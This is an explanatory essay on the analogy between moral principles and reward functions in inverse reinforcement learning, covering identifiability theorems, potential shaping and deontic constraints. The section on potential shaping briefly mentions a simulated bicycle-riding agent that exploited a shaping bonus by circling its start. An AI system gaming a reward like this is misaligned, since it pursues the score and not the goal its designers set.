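# Moral principles as reward functions: where the analogy breaks down

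## What does it mean to treat a moral principle as a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a computer science technique for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation so that the person's actual behaviour scores highest. Since about 2015, some computer scientists and cognitive scientists have applied IRL, or close relatives of it, to morality. They treat choices and judgments in particular cases as the behaviour, and moral principles as the reward function behind it. IRL then looks like a formal model of how people have always reasoned informally from cases to principles. Part of the appeal is that researchers have proved theorems about how much of a reward function can be inferred from behaviour, but those theorems apply to ethics only to the extent that moral principles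 resemble reward functions.

### A promise in numbers

Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and that morning someone offers her a concert ticket. Reinforcement learning, which IRL inverts, describes her situation using states, actions and chances. A state describes how things stand, and Ana starts in the state "promise outstanding". She has two actions, helping and going to the concert. If she helps, she moves to the state "trusted". If she goes to the concert, there is an even chance that her friend forgives her and she moves to "trusted"; otherwise she moves to "distrusted". She then stays in that state week after week. The states, actions and chances make up the environment, in which nothing is yet good or bad.

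The reward function supplies that. Suppose the concert is worth 3, carrying boxes 0, each later week of trust 1 and each week of distrust 0. Ana maximises the expected value of the whole stream of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, rather than just the immediate reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every week she has to wait for it. With γ at 0.9, lasting trust is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Helping is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the concert 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so she helps. With γ at 0.5, lasting trust is worth only 2. Helping is then worth 1 and the concert 3.5, so she breaks her promise.

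A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. The standard theory also requires rewards to be Markov, meaning that they may depend on the present state and action but not on how the state came about. The promise can therefore affect the reward only if the description of Saturday morning includes it.

The reward function above gives no value to keeping a promise for its own sake. Ana helps for the sake of the friendship. A different reward function could assign −5 to breaking a promise, 3 to the concert and nothing to trust. Helping would then total 0 and going to the concert −2, so she would still help. A neighbour who saw her carrying boxes could not tell which of the two reward functions she had.

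A neighbour who tries to infer Ana's reward function from her behaviour faces the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, describes reinforcement learning as going from reward and environment to behaviour, and IRL as going from behaviour and environment to reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem an early formal treatment, starting with a characterisation of all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. In the usual set-up, the observer knows everything about the environment except the rewards. The observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward leads to action. If Ana always does what is best by her own reward function, seeing her spend one Saturday carrying boxes instead of going to the concert rules out every reward function that ranks the concert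 higher. If she sometimes slips, the same observation only makes those reward functions less likely.

Kasenberg gives two reasons for using a reward function instead of copying what Ana does. An observer never sees behaviour in every possible situation, and may not be able to perform the same actions. A reward function can extend to new situations. People want the same from a moral principle, which is a large part of why the comparison is tempting.

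### The analogy, item by item

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Moral inquiry |
|---|---|
| State | A case, described by its morally relevant facts |
| Action | An option open to the person in the case |
| Chances of moving between states | What would probably follow from each option |
| Policy | A body of verdicts covering all the cases |
| Reward function | The principle, or weighted set of principles, behind the verdicts |
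| Behavioural model | An account of how reliably people judge or act by their principles |
| Inferring the reward function | Reasoning from verdicts to principles |

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) states the central part of the analogy most exactly. It takes an environment without rewards and gives each moral theory a "choice-worthiness function", which scores every action in every state together with its immediate outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman call this function analogous to a standard reward function because, by the theory's own standard, the best policy maximises the sum of choice-worthiness over time. They acknowledge that this requires scores for every state and action, and that the scores must be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. They also point out that philosophers tend to discuss choices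 between whole possible worlds, whereas a reinforcement learner takes small steps whose moral significance may depend on much later consequences.

Writers differ on what the reward function corresponds to. Ecoffet and Lehman treat it as a whole moral theory, while others break it into parts. In the common linear version, the reward for an action is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures some feature of the action (a life saved, a promise broken) and each w is the weight of that feature. A principle such as "keep your promises" is then one term in the sum, and the reward function is the theory that balances it against the rest. The distinction matters only when a theory has more than one principle, because the total reward for an action is then not enough to determine how much each term contributed.

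The policy row is only an approximate match. A policy selects what to do, while a moral verdict sorts the options into permissible, required and wrong. One natural way to translate between them is to call an act permissible if no alternative scores higher, and required if every alternative scores lower. This makes every act short of the best wrong, which is a substantive and demanding moral claim.

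Converting a principle into a list of numbers also loses the reasons for valuing things. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values (2025)* gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record that she values both, but not that she values one because of the other. Moral principles are supposed to supply this kind of reason.

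### Who has proposed it

Russell's proposal is the best known, and it concerns human values generally. In an essay for the website Edge, he described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is to its owner, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell thought the evidence was plentiful, since people have written down and filmed a great deal of human action and also "our attitudes to those actions". He called these attitudes crucial, and they are much closer to moral verdicts than making coffee is. In slides for a talk, though, he named human behaviour as the best source of information about human values.

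Researchers turned to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because values are hard to write down. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the example of a utility function that encompasses an entire body of law. They wrote that even a literal rendering of the law is far beyond anyone's ability, and that it would work badly because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law flexibly and with background values of their own. IRL might avoid this problem by inferring the preferences of a "rational or nearly rational actor". Accordingly, in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place IRL at the bottom-up end of their scale of methods, where designers state no moral principle in advance.

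Russell's proposal falls short of the full analogy. In a passage from his 2019 book, quoted in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says the "first and most common misunderstanding" is that he wants to install a single idealised value system in machines. Learning what people prefer is a different project from learning which moral principles are correct.

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) posits a single "true" ethical utility function, hidden from the agent, which the agent must identify through indirect observation. It suggests inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one way to do this. One of its two test cases is a deliberately silly problem taken from Stuart Armstrong. An agent gives even odds to two hypotheses, that baking people cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking one cake scores 1 if the cake hypothesis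 is true, killing three people scores 3 if the killing hypothesis is true, and either act scores 0 if its hypothesis is false. Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, and killing at once has an expected value of 1.5. The agent chooses to ask someone first and then act on the answer, because that has an expected value of 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3).

The arithmetic shows that an agent uncertain about its reward function can have good reason to learn more before acting. It shows little about moral inquiry, since Abel and colleagues wrote down both candidate functions in advance and made the answer always correct. In their other case, a robot must decide whether to fetch an object from a burning room, and the hidden "ethical" fact is whether the owner cares more about the object or the robot. That is a fact about the owner's preferences, and calling it ethical assumes the step from preference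 to morality that Russell declined to take.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, objected to both proposals. They argued that when people judge an act, they consider the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms in force, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. They doubted that a system could learn all this by inferring preferences from behaviour.

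The cognitive scientists Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) came to the analogy by asking, in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, how a child who sees a few adults make a few decisions learns principles that apply to strangers. They defined a moral theory as a weighted set of principles for how to value other people, and modelled the child as inferring the weights from adults' actions and judgments. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, then fitted a model of this kind to answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model assigns each outcome a utility, which is a weighted sum of 18 abstract features such as "old" or "doctor". The more the utility of swerving exceeds that of staying on course, the more likely the respondent is to choose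 swerving. A difference of 0 gives even odds, and a difference of 2 gives a probability of about 88 per cent. Kim and colleagues call the weights themselves "moral principles".

This is the most literal version of the analogy, though each dilemma is a single choice with no later steps, so it involves no discounting or planning. The model learned from eight of each person's answers and predicted the other five better than three simpler models did. This is decent evidence that weights can summarise such choices, but weaker evidence about people's principles, because a respondent whose answers yield a positive weight on "female" might well refuse to defend that weight as a moral principle.

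In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) treat each value as a separate reward and a person's value system as the weights used to add those rewards together. They test the method on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers choosing routes. They explicitly take a consequentialist stance, on which the goodness of outcomes determines what is right.

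### The like-minded teachers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the analogy as a claim about morality. It models many teachers who share an underlying reward function with weights w*. Each teacher i has personal weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise, and follows the optimal policy for wᵢ. The learner observes all the teachers and tries to find a policy that performs well under w*.

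Noothigattu and colleagues suggest thinking of w* as a common set of moral propositions. To justify the assumption of a shared core, they appeal to a comparison that John Rawls drew in 1971. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that competent speakers have grammatical principles in mind but speak imperfectly because of distraction, limited memory and error. Rawls, as Noothigattu and colleagues read him, held that people likewise share a moral grammar that their conduct only approximates.

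The comparison fits their model imperfectly. Chomsky's speakers all know the same grammar but make mistakes in using it, whereas the model's teachers have slightly different principles and apply them without error. Averaging over teachers helps only if their principles scatter around the right one. If every teacher shared a prejudice, it would shift the average, and the learner would treat it as part of w*. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry in their ethics statement, warning against learning from people whose values do not centre on a reasonable moral system.

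Noothigattu and colleagues show that some standard IRL algorithms do about as well, judged by the shared weights w*, as picking one teacher at random and always following that teacher. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better, even with infinitely many teachers. The proof uses a single state with three actions. One action serves two considerations moderately well, and each of the others serves one consideration very well but slightly sets back the other. The shared weights count both considerations equally, so the balanced action is best. But noise leads many teachers to favour one consideration over the other, and the numbers can be set so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features and construct a second set of shared weights, under which a different action is best but the teachers still split into equal thirds, so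 an algorithm can't tell from their choices which action is best.

They also found a more encouraging result for single-state problems. When the evidence determines the best action, and under some further conditions on the noise and the features, their algorithm can recover that action even if few teachers choose it. In simulations with 500 teachers, it often found the best action where a simple majority count picked the wrong one. If moral error had the tidy statistical form they assume, a community's behavior could reveal a moral principle even if most of its members failed to follow it.

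### Expressing a principle and identifying it

Philosophers of science, following Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, call theories underdetermined when all the available evidence fits several theories that explain it in conflicting ways. Baumann proposes in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* that ethics may have a counterpart, with considered judgments about cases as the evidence. One person thinks breaking a promise to a friend is wrong because it wrongs the friend, another because it harms trust, and the two might agree about every possible case. This underdetermination would remain even if everyone's judgments were precise and everyone agreed on every case.

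The analogy between moral principles and reward functions conflates two separate questions. The question of expression is whether any reward function has an optimal policy that matches a given principle's verdicts. The question of identification is whether, if such a reward function exists, enough evidence would single it out. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seems well suited to studying the analogy, but its identifiability theorems address only identification.

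A reward function can express a principle even if the data don't allow us to identify that function. One can express Ana's respect for promises, but what she did on Saturday could also be explained by fondness for her friend. The like-minded teachers are assumed to share a reward function, yet in the worst case infinite data would not be enough to determine even which action it favours.

Failure of expression is harder to notice. Suppose no reward function matches a woman's principle. An algorithm that infers a reward function from her verdicts can still return the one that fits best, and more verdicts may only make that estimate more precise. The output may give no sign that her principle was never among the candidates. A theorem that counts the reward functions compatible with her verdicts would also omit her principle.

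## What do the identifiability theorems prove?

If a person always does what is best by her reward function, even unlimited observation reveals very little about that function. If a reward function gives the same number to every action in every state, nothing she does can change her total, so every policy is optimal and the function fits whatever she does. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggested choosing, from all the reward functions that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This gives an algorithm a function to return, but the choice is a heuristic, and the observed behaviour doesn't support that function over the others that fit.

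Ruling out constant reward functions would not help an observer much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that one can also assign any positive number to the action Ana takes in each state and 0 to every other action. This reward function fits her conduct perfectly but only restates it.

### Moving value from consequences to acts

Other rivals are serious accounts of a person's motives, and an operation called potential shaping generates many of them. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied this operation because programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program towards its goal, and the extra rewards can backfire. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper give the example of a simulated bicycle rider that earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding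 away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Over the whole sequence, every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

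Ana's first reward function gave 3 to the concert, 0 to helping and 1 to each later week of trust, with γ at 0.9. Let the potentials be 9 for "promise outstanding", 10 for "trusted" and 0 for "distrusted", which are the total rewards she can expect from each state if she chooses well. The new reward for a week of trust is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for helping is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The concert gives 3 + 9 − 9 = 3 if her friend forgives her and 3 + 0 − 9 = −6 if not, which averages −1.5. Trust now earns no reward and the whole penalty falls on Saturday's choice, but helping is still better than the concert by 1.5.

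Only the average reward matters to Ana, so a flat −1.5 for going to the concert would lead to the same choices. Multiplying all the rewards by 4/3 turns −1.5 into −2, the value of going to the concert under her second reward function, which penalised breaking a promise. The neighbour's two hypotheses, that Ana cares about the friendship and that she cares about the promise, therefore give the same reward function after shaping, averaging and rescaling.

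Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If we assume nothing further about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of reward change, apart from changes of scale, that is certain to preserve the best policies. In a single known environment, many other changes also preserve them.

### What imperfect conduct reveals

A perfectly optimal agent makes the same choice whether one option is better by 0.1 or by 100, so her choices don't reveal the size of the difference. Cao and colleagues therefore study someone whose mistakes follow a regular pattern. She maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, where entropy measures how unpredictable they are. When λ is close to 0, she nearly always takes the best action, and when it is large, she chooses almost at random.

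Write f(s,a) for the reward, v(s) for the value of being in state s, and E[v(s′)] for the expected value of the next state. Taking action a in state s is then worth Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] in total. Cao and colleagues start from a standard result about such an agent, that she takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives λ log π(a|s) = f(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s). Solving for the reward gives

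f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

An observer who watches for long enough learns π, and the set-up supplies λ, γ and the environment, but the values v are still unknown. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be anything. Whatever number we choose for each state, we can calculate a reward function f from the formula. A person with that reward function would behave exactly as observed, and the chosen numbers would be the true values of her states.

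The proof uses the equation that defines the value of a state for such an agent, v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where the sum runs over her actions. With f from the formula, each term of the sum becomes π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side reduces to v(s), and so v solves the equation. It is the only solution, because discounting makes the largest gap between any two solutions at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, that gap must be 0.

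Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of nk numbers. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. If a description of Ana's life had 1,000 states with two actions in each, her reward function would consist of 2,000 numbers, and unlimited observation of her choices would leave 1,000 of them free.

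Economists who estimate preferences from choices knew much of this earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from a finite list of states to continuous ranges of states and actions, where the observer also can't detect changes to the reward for events with zero probability.

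If v is 0 everywhere, the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of how often the person takes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this function as a convenient representative of all the reward functions that fit. As a moral principle, it would amount to "do what you usually do". Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, which means assuming that the person ignores the future. Using such a method, we would conclude that Ana values keeping promises in itself, because the method rules out the possibility that she keeps them for their future consequences.

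### A promise kept four times in five

Suppose Ana faces many promises like Saturday's and keeps 80 per cent of them, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Write the formula once for keeping and once for breaking, and subtract. The term v(s) drops out, leaving

f(keep) − f(break) = log(0.8/0.2) − 0.9D,

where D is how much more the state after keeping is worth than the state after breaking. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386.

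If the two later states are equally valuable, D is 0 and keeping the promise has an immediate reward 1.386 higher than breaking it. Ana then looks like someone who values keeping her word for its own sake. If keeping the promise leads to a state worth 2 more, the difference in immediate reward is 1.386 − 1.8 = −0.414, so keeping it is less attractive in itself and she does it for what follows. If D is about 1.54, the difference is 0 and she is indifferent to promises in themselves. If keeping the promise leads to a state worth 1 less, its immediate reward has to be 2.286 higher, as it might be for someone who keeps her word even when it leaves her worse off.

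All of these reward functions predict that she keeps 80 per cent of her promises, so watching her for another thousand Saturdays would measure that rate more precisely without distinguishing between the functions. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL. The corresponding question in ethics, whether promises matter in themselves or only through their effects, is one of the oldest disagreements between moral theories, and the theorem leaves it open.

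### Two people, or two environments

An observer can narrow down the reward function by comparing people who value the future differently. Suppose Ana, whose γ is 0.9, and her brother Ben, whose γ is 0.5, share the reward function that values trust, and that λ is 1 for both. Helping is then worth 1.5 more than the concert to Ana and 2.5 less to Ben, so she helps 82 per cent of the time and he helps 8 per cent. Now suppose instead that both care only about the promise, with a flat −1.5 for going to the concert. Their patience then makes no difference, and both help 82 per cent of the time. The observer can therefore distinguish the two hypotheses by Ben's conduct but not by Ana's.

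The observer can even recover the numbers. Let x be the immediate advantage of helping over the concert, and y the advantage of a week of trust over a week of distrust. The concert carries an even chance of lasting distrust, which lowers Ana's expected future value by 4.5y and Ben's by 0.5y. Their conduct gives two equations, x + 4.5y = 1.5 and x + 0.5y = −2.5. The solution, x = −3 and y = 1, matches the rewards they started with.

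Cao and colleagues proved the general version. Suppose two people have the same reward function but different discount rates, or live in environments where the same actions lead to different places. With n states and k actions, their two policies yield nk equations in 2n unknowns, which are the values each person attaches to the states. If the equations are varied enough, only one reward function fits both people, up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a checkable condition for "varied enough". A matrix built from the two environments and discount rates must have rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. They proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.

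When only the discount rate differs, the matrix of differences between the available actions' effects on what happens next must have rank n − 1. Ana and Ben's environment has three states, so the rank would have to be 2, but it is only 1 because Saturday is the only time their choice changes anything. One more number remains undetermined, since adding the same amount to both of Saturday's options would change neither sibling's behaviour. That amount represents how good or bad it is to have a promise outstanding. An observer would need it to predict whether Ana will make another promise.

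Observing a single person may be enough to identify her reward function if she faces a known deadline. If Ana is emigrating in ten weeks and keeps promises only to maintain local trust, we would expect her to keep fewer of them as her departure approaches. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and others, gave conditions under which such changes in behavior determine the reward function up to a constant. Among other things, the rewards must stay the same over time, and the observer must know how much the final state is worth.

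In some environments, observing any number of people would not be enough to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with a feature that changes independently of actions and the rest of the situation, such as the weather in a simple model. People can't make a sunny day more likely, so their choices can't reveal how much a sunny day is worth in itself.

The remaining way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume more about the reward function. Rolland and colleagues found that identification becomes easier if the reward function is linear in a few given features. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead favours reward functions with a simple structure, for example ones with few non-zero entries. Engineers may have good reasons for such assumptions, but much of the disagreement in ethics is about which features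 of an act matter.

### How the behavioural model changes the answer

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what stays ambiguous about the reward function under the three most common behavioural models. These are the optimal agent, Cao and colleagues' entropy-maximising agent, and the Boltzmann-rational agent. The last two both choose better actions more often than worse ones, but the Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if she would choose perfectly from then on, whereas the entropy-maximising agent accounts for her future randomness.

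| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward function that conduct cannot reveal | What all the fitting functions agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state | Which policies are best |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |
| Entropy-maximising | Potential shaping, and redistribution between outcomes | The ranking of all policies |

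Redistribution means changing the rewards for particular outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. It appears here because Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on how an action turns out, which Cao and colleagues did not. Ana would make the same choice whether the concert is worth 3 regardless, or 13 if her friend forgives her and −7 if not. Philosophers who ask whether a broken promise is less wrong when it happens to do no harm are asking about this difference, and we can't answer their question from her choices on Saturday.

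The table also shows that random error is informative. With λ at 1, a person for whom the concert is worse by 1.5 helps 82 per cent of the time, and one for whom it is worse by 2 helps 88 per cent of the time. If both were optimal agents, they would help every time, so their choices would not reveal the difference. Even the entry for optimal agents assumes that the observer learns every action that ties for best in each state, which in the analogy is a complete list of permissible acts. An observer who sees only one of several tied actions may be unable to work out which policies are best.

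For noisy agents, Skalse and Abate consider the remaining ambiguity unproblematic as long as the observer uses the reward function in the environment where the agent was observed. In other environments, the ambiguity can matter a great deal. Suppose Ana always chooses optimally and her friend becomes more forgiving. Once the chance of forgiveness exceeds two thirds, Ana will go to the concert if she cares about trust, but she will still help if she has a flat aversion to breaking promises. These two reward functions agreed completely when the chance was one half.

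Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. Under all three models, data from one environment can't guarantee the right policy in another where actions have even slightly different effects. The same is true when the discount rate changes, provided actions have any effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the change, some functions that fit the old data equally well are at distance 1 in the new setting.

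Redistribution shows how this can happen. If we add 1,000 to the concert's reward when Ana's friend forgives her and subtract 1,000 when the friend does not, the changes cancel on average at even odds. At a 51 per cent chance of forgiveness, they add 20 on average, which outweighs everything else in her reward function. This is a worst case, and an observer with good grounds for ruling out such extreme functions would be better off, but the theorem does not provide those grounds. Rolland and colleagues partly address the problem by giving conditions under which data from several environments determine the best policy in a new one, even though the reward function remains uncertain.

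These results assume the environment doesn't respond strategically, but Ana's friend might. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies settings where agents respond to one another. It replaces exact recovery with the weaker goal of finding a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses. Observing a single fixed pair of policies is sometimes not enough to achieve even this weaker goal.

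### What the theorems assume

All these theorems assume that the data are unlimited, the observer knows the behavioural model, and the person has a scalar Markov reward function.

Unlimited data here means that Cao and colleagues' observer sees every action in every state infinitely often, while many moral predicaments arise once in a lifetime. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats estimation from limited data as a further problem, since errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward. Cao and colleagues' formula also requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, because it uses the logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm of 0 is not a finite number. The formula therefore doesn't apply to someone who would never break a promise.

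Knowing the behavioural model includes knowing how noisy a person's choices are and how heavily she discounts the future. Skalse and Abate found that mistakes about noise are fairly harmless, since they only rescale the inferred rewards. But even a mild mistake about the discount rate or the environment can lead to very large errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer who has to infer a person's rationality and her rewards together is in an even worse position.

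The assumption that matters most for the analogy with moral principles is that a reward function exists. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that not every task can be expressed as maximising a reward function, and that IRL generally avoids this difficulty by assuming that the person is maximising one. One person's conduct can't test this assumption if her choices depend only on her present state and she has some chance of taking every action, because the formula then always gives a reward function that fits.

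We can test the model by comparing several people. If Ana helps 82 per cent of the time and Ben 8 per cent, a sister with the same reward function and a discount factor γ of 0.8 should help 27 per cent of the time. If she helps 60 per cent of the time instead, the three may not share a reward function, they may not make errors in the way the model assumes, or they may act on principles that no reward function expresses. We couldn't tell which from the percentages alone.

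## Can a reward function forbid an act that would prevent more acts of the same kind?

Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless Vera kills a sixth, in which case the five will certainly live. Howard uses this case in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* to illustrate a deontic constraint, a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would prevent more acts of that kind. Many people think Vera must not kill the sixth stranger. Portmore gives a milder example in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, where commonsense morality prohibits breaking a promise even to stop two other people from breaking promises that matter just as much. Constraints are an obvious difficulty for reward functions because an agent that maximises a total would seem to prefer one killing to five.

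### Whose killings count

Suppose a reward function gives −1 for every killing, whoever commits it, and the mafia act at once, so discounting makes no difference. Vera's total is −1 if she kills and −5 if she refuses, because the mafia then kill five people, so the best policy is to kill. Robert Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights" (Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). It counts violations of rights instead of happiness, but it still requires everyone to get the best total.

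Suppose an observer assumes that Vera has a reward function of this form, with a reward of w for each killing. Her refusal to kill the sixth stranger is optimal only if 5w is at least w, so w can't be negative. On an ordinary day she could kill a passer-by for no reason but doesn't, which is optimal only if w isn't positive. Only w = 0 fits both facts, so the observer would wrongly conclude that Vera, who won't kill even to save five people, is indifferent to killing.

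The fix is to penalise only the killings that Vera herself commits. She then loses 1 if she kills the stranger and nothing if she refuses, so she refuses. This is easy to write down, because a reward function already scores one agent's actions. Many people could share the same reward function, as long as it penalises the feature "the agent kills" and not "someone is killed". Observers usually choose the features before they look at any behaviour, and that choice can determine whether a constraint is among the candidates they consider.

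Philosophers call this kind of restatement consequentializing. It turns a moral theory into an instruction to bring about the best-ranked outcome, while keeping the theory's verdicts. James Dreier described the basic method in 1993, which is to count whatever is morally relevant about an act, according to the theory, as part of the act's consequences. If the theory prohibits breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

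The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that restating a moral theory as a form of consequentialism takes an extra step when the theory includes constraints. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a ranking that is the same for everyone would favor Abe breaking his. Consequentializers therefore usually make the ranking of outcomes relative to the agent. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word and the other two break theirs. A bystander has no such reason to prefer it. Brown lists Dreier, Louise (2004, *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*) and Portmore among those who have claimed that every moral theory can be restated this way, or something close to it.

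Howard works through a case from the philosopher Mark Schroeder in which a single ranking of outcomes for everyone leads to a contradiction. Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill someone, and each could prevent the other two from killing by doing so himself. Assume that an additional killing always makes an outcome worse. If Hans must not kill, then Franz and Jens both killing ranks above Hans killing alone, which ranks above Hans and Franz both killing. If Jens must not kill, then Hans and Franz both killing ranks above Jens killing alone, which ranks above Franz and Jens both killing. So each pair of killings ranks above the other. The contradiction disappears if each man has his own ranking.

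Schroeder doubts that we understand what "better relative to Hans" means. "Better for Hans" is a familiar idea, but a theory on which everyone should pursue what is better for them would be a form of egoism. Consequentialism owes much of its appeal to the thought that it is always permissible to do what is best, and Schroeder argues that this thought concerns plain goodness. Some consequentializers reply that the outcome that is better relative to Hans is simply the one he has more reason to prefer. This dispute matters more to someone who reads an inferred reward function as an account of what is good than to someone who only wants to predict what Hans will do. For prediction, the rewards only have to produce the right policy.

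Howard keeps a single ranking by distinguishing the outcome "I kill" from the outcome "Hans kills", even when Hans is thinking about both. The first can be an outcome only of Hans's own choices, so ranking it very low doesn't affect what Franz or Jens should do. Howard admits that it is odd for an outcome's value to depend on how someone thinks of it, and mainly wants to show that the position is consistent.

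Another objection is that agent-relative value gives the wrong reason for the right verdict. Christopher Howard argues that it makes Vera's refusal a self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the reason should be the value of the stranger she would have to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies for the consequentializers that Vera's duty to respect the stranger may be what gives her reason to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill. Either way, the −1 assigned to her killings doesn't include the reason for assigning it.

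### Killing one person to undo one's own crime

The repair fails in a variant of the case. Suppose Vera has hidden a bomb that will kill five people in ten steps. She now regrets it, but she can stop the bomb only by killing a bystander immediately. Her reward function gives −1 for each death she causes, at the time of the death, and γ is 0.95. Killing the bystander yields a return of −1 and refraining yields −5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ −2.99, so a maximiser kills the bystander. Counting only Vera's own killings doesn't help, because she would cause all the deaths.

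Nozick's version of the constraint still prohibits the killing. Portmore explains that Nozick's side constraints hold even for an agent who aims to minimise her own violations. They rest on the Kantian principle that nobody may sacrifice a person for other ends without their consent, and the bystander hasn't consented to die for Vera's past crime. Someone might reply that Vera owes the five more than a stranger would, since she put them in danger, but anyone who agrees with Nozick needs a different reward function.

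Lowering the discount factor γ could make Vera refrain, but for the wrong reason, because she would refrain only by caring less about later harm. With the bomb ten steps away, she refrains if 5γ¹⁰ is less than 1, which means a γ below about 0.85. If the bomb were one step away, γ would have to be below 0.2, and she would then care very little about any later harm.

Some consequentializers would make value relative to times as well as to agents. Howard quotes Portmore's remark that the rankings may need to be time-relative, and notes that Louise and Michael Smith have raised similar considerations. On such a view, Vera today ranks her killing someone today below her killing several people later. Discounting also gives present killings more weight than later ones, but only by a ratio that the discount factor γ fixes, and the same γ applies to everything else she cares about. A γ low enough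 to make one present killing outweigh many later ones would therefore make her careless about the future in general, which a time-relative constraint must avoid.

A simpler remedy is to attach the penalty to the act of killing instead of the death. Vera has then already incurred the penalty for planting the bomb, and nothing she does now can change it. Killing the bystander would add a penalty of 1 and refraining would add none, so she refrains. But this reward function also gives her no reason to phone the police, even if they could defuse the bomb. She needs a separate reward for saving lives, and a larger penalty for killing so that this reward doesn't lead her to kill the bystander. With a reward of 1 for each life saved and a penalty of 1,000 for each act of killing, she would phone the police if she could, and she would not kill to save five.

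This brings the constraint close to what Portmore calls the teleological approach, on which an agent weighs her aim of not killing against her other aims. At a penalty of 1,000, for example, she would kill one person to save a couple of thousand at once. The side-constraint approach involves no such weighing. It is a further question whether any reward function can express a prohibition on killing that holds no matter how many people it would save.

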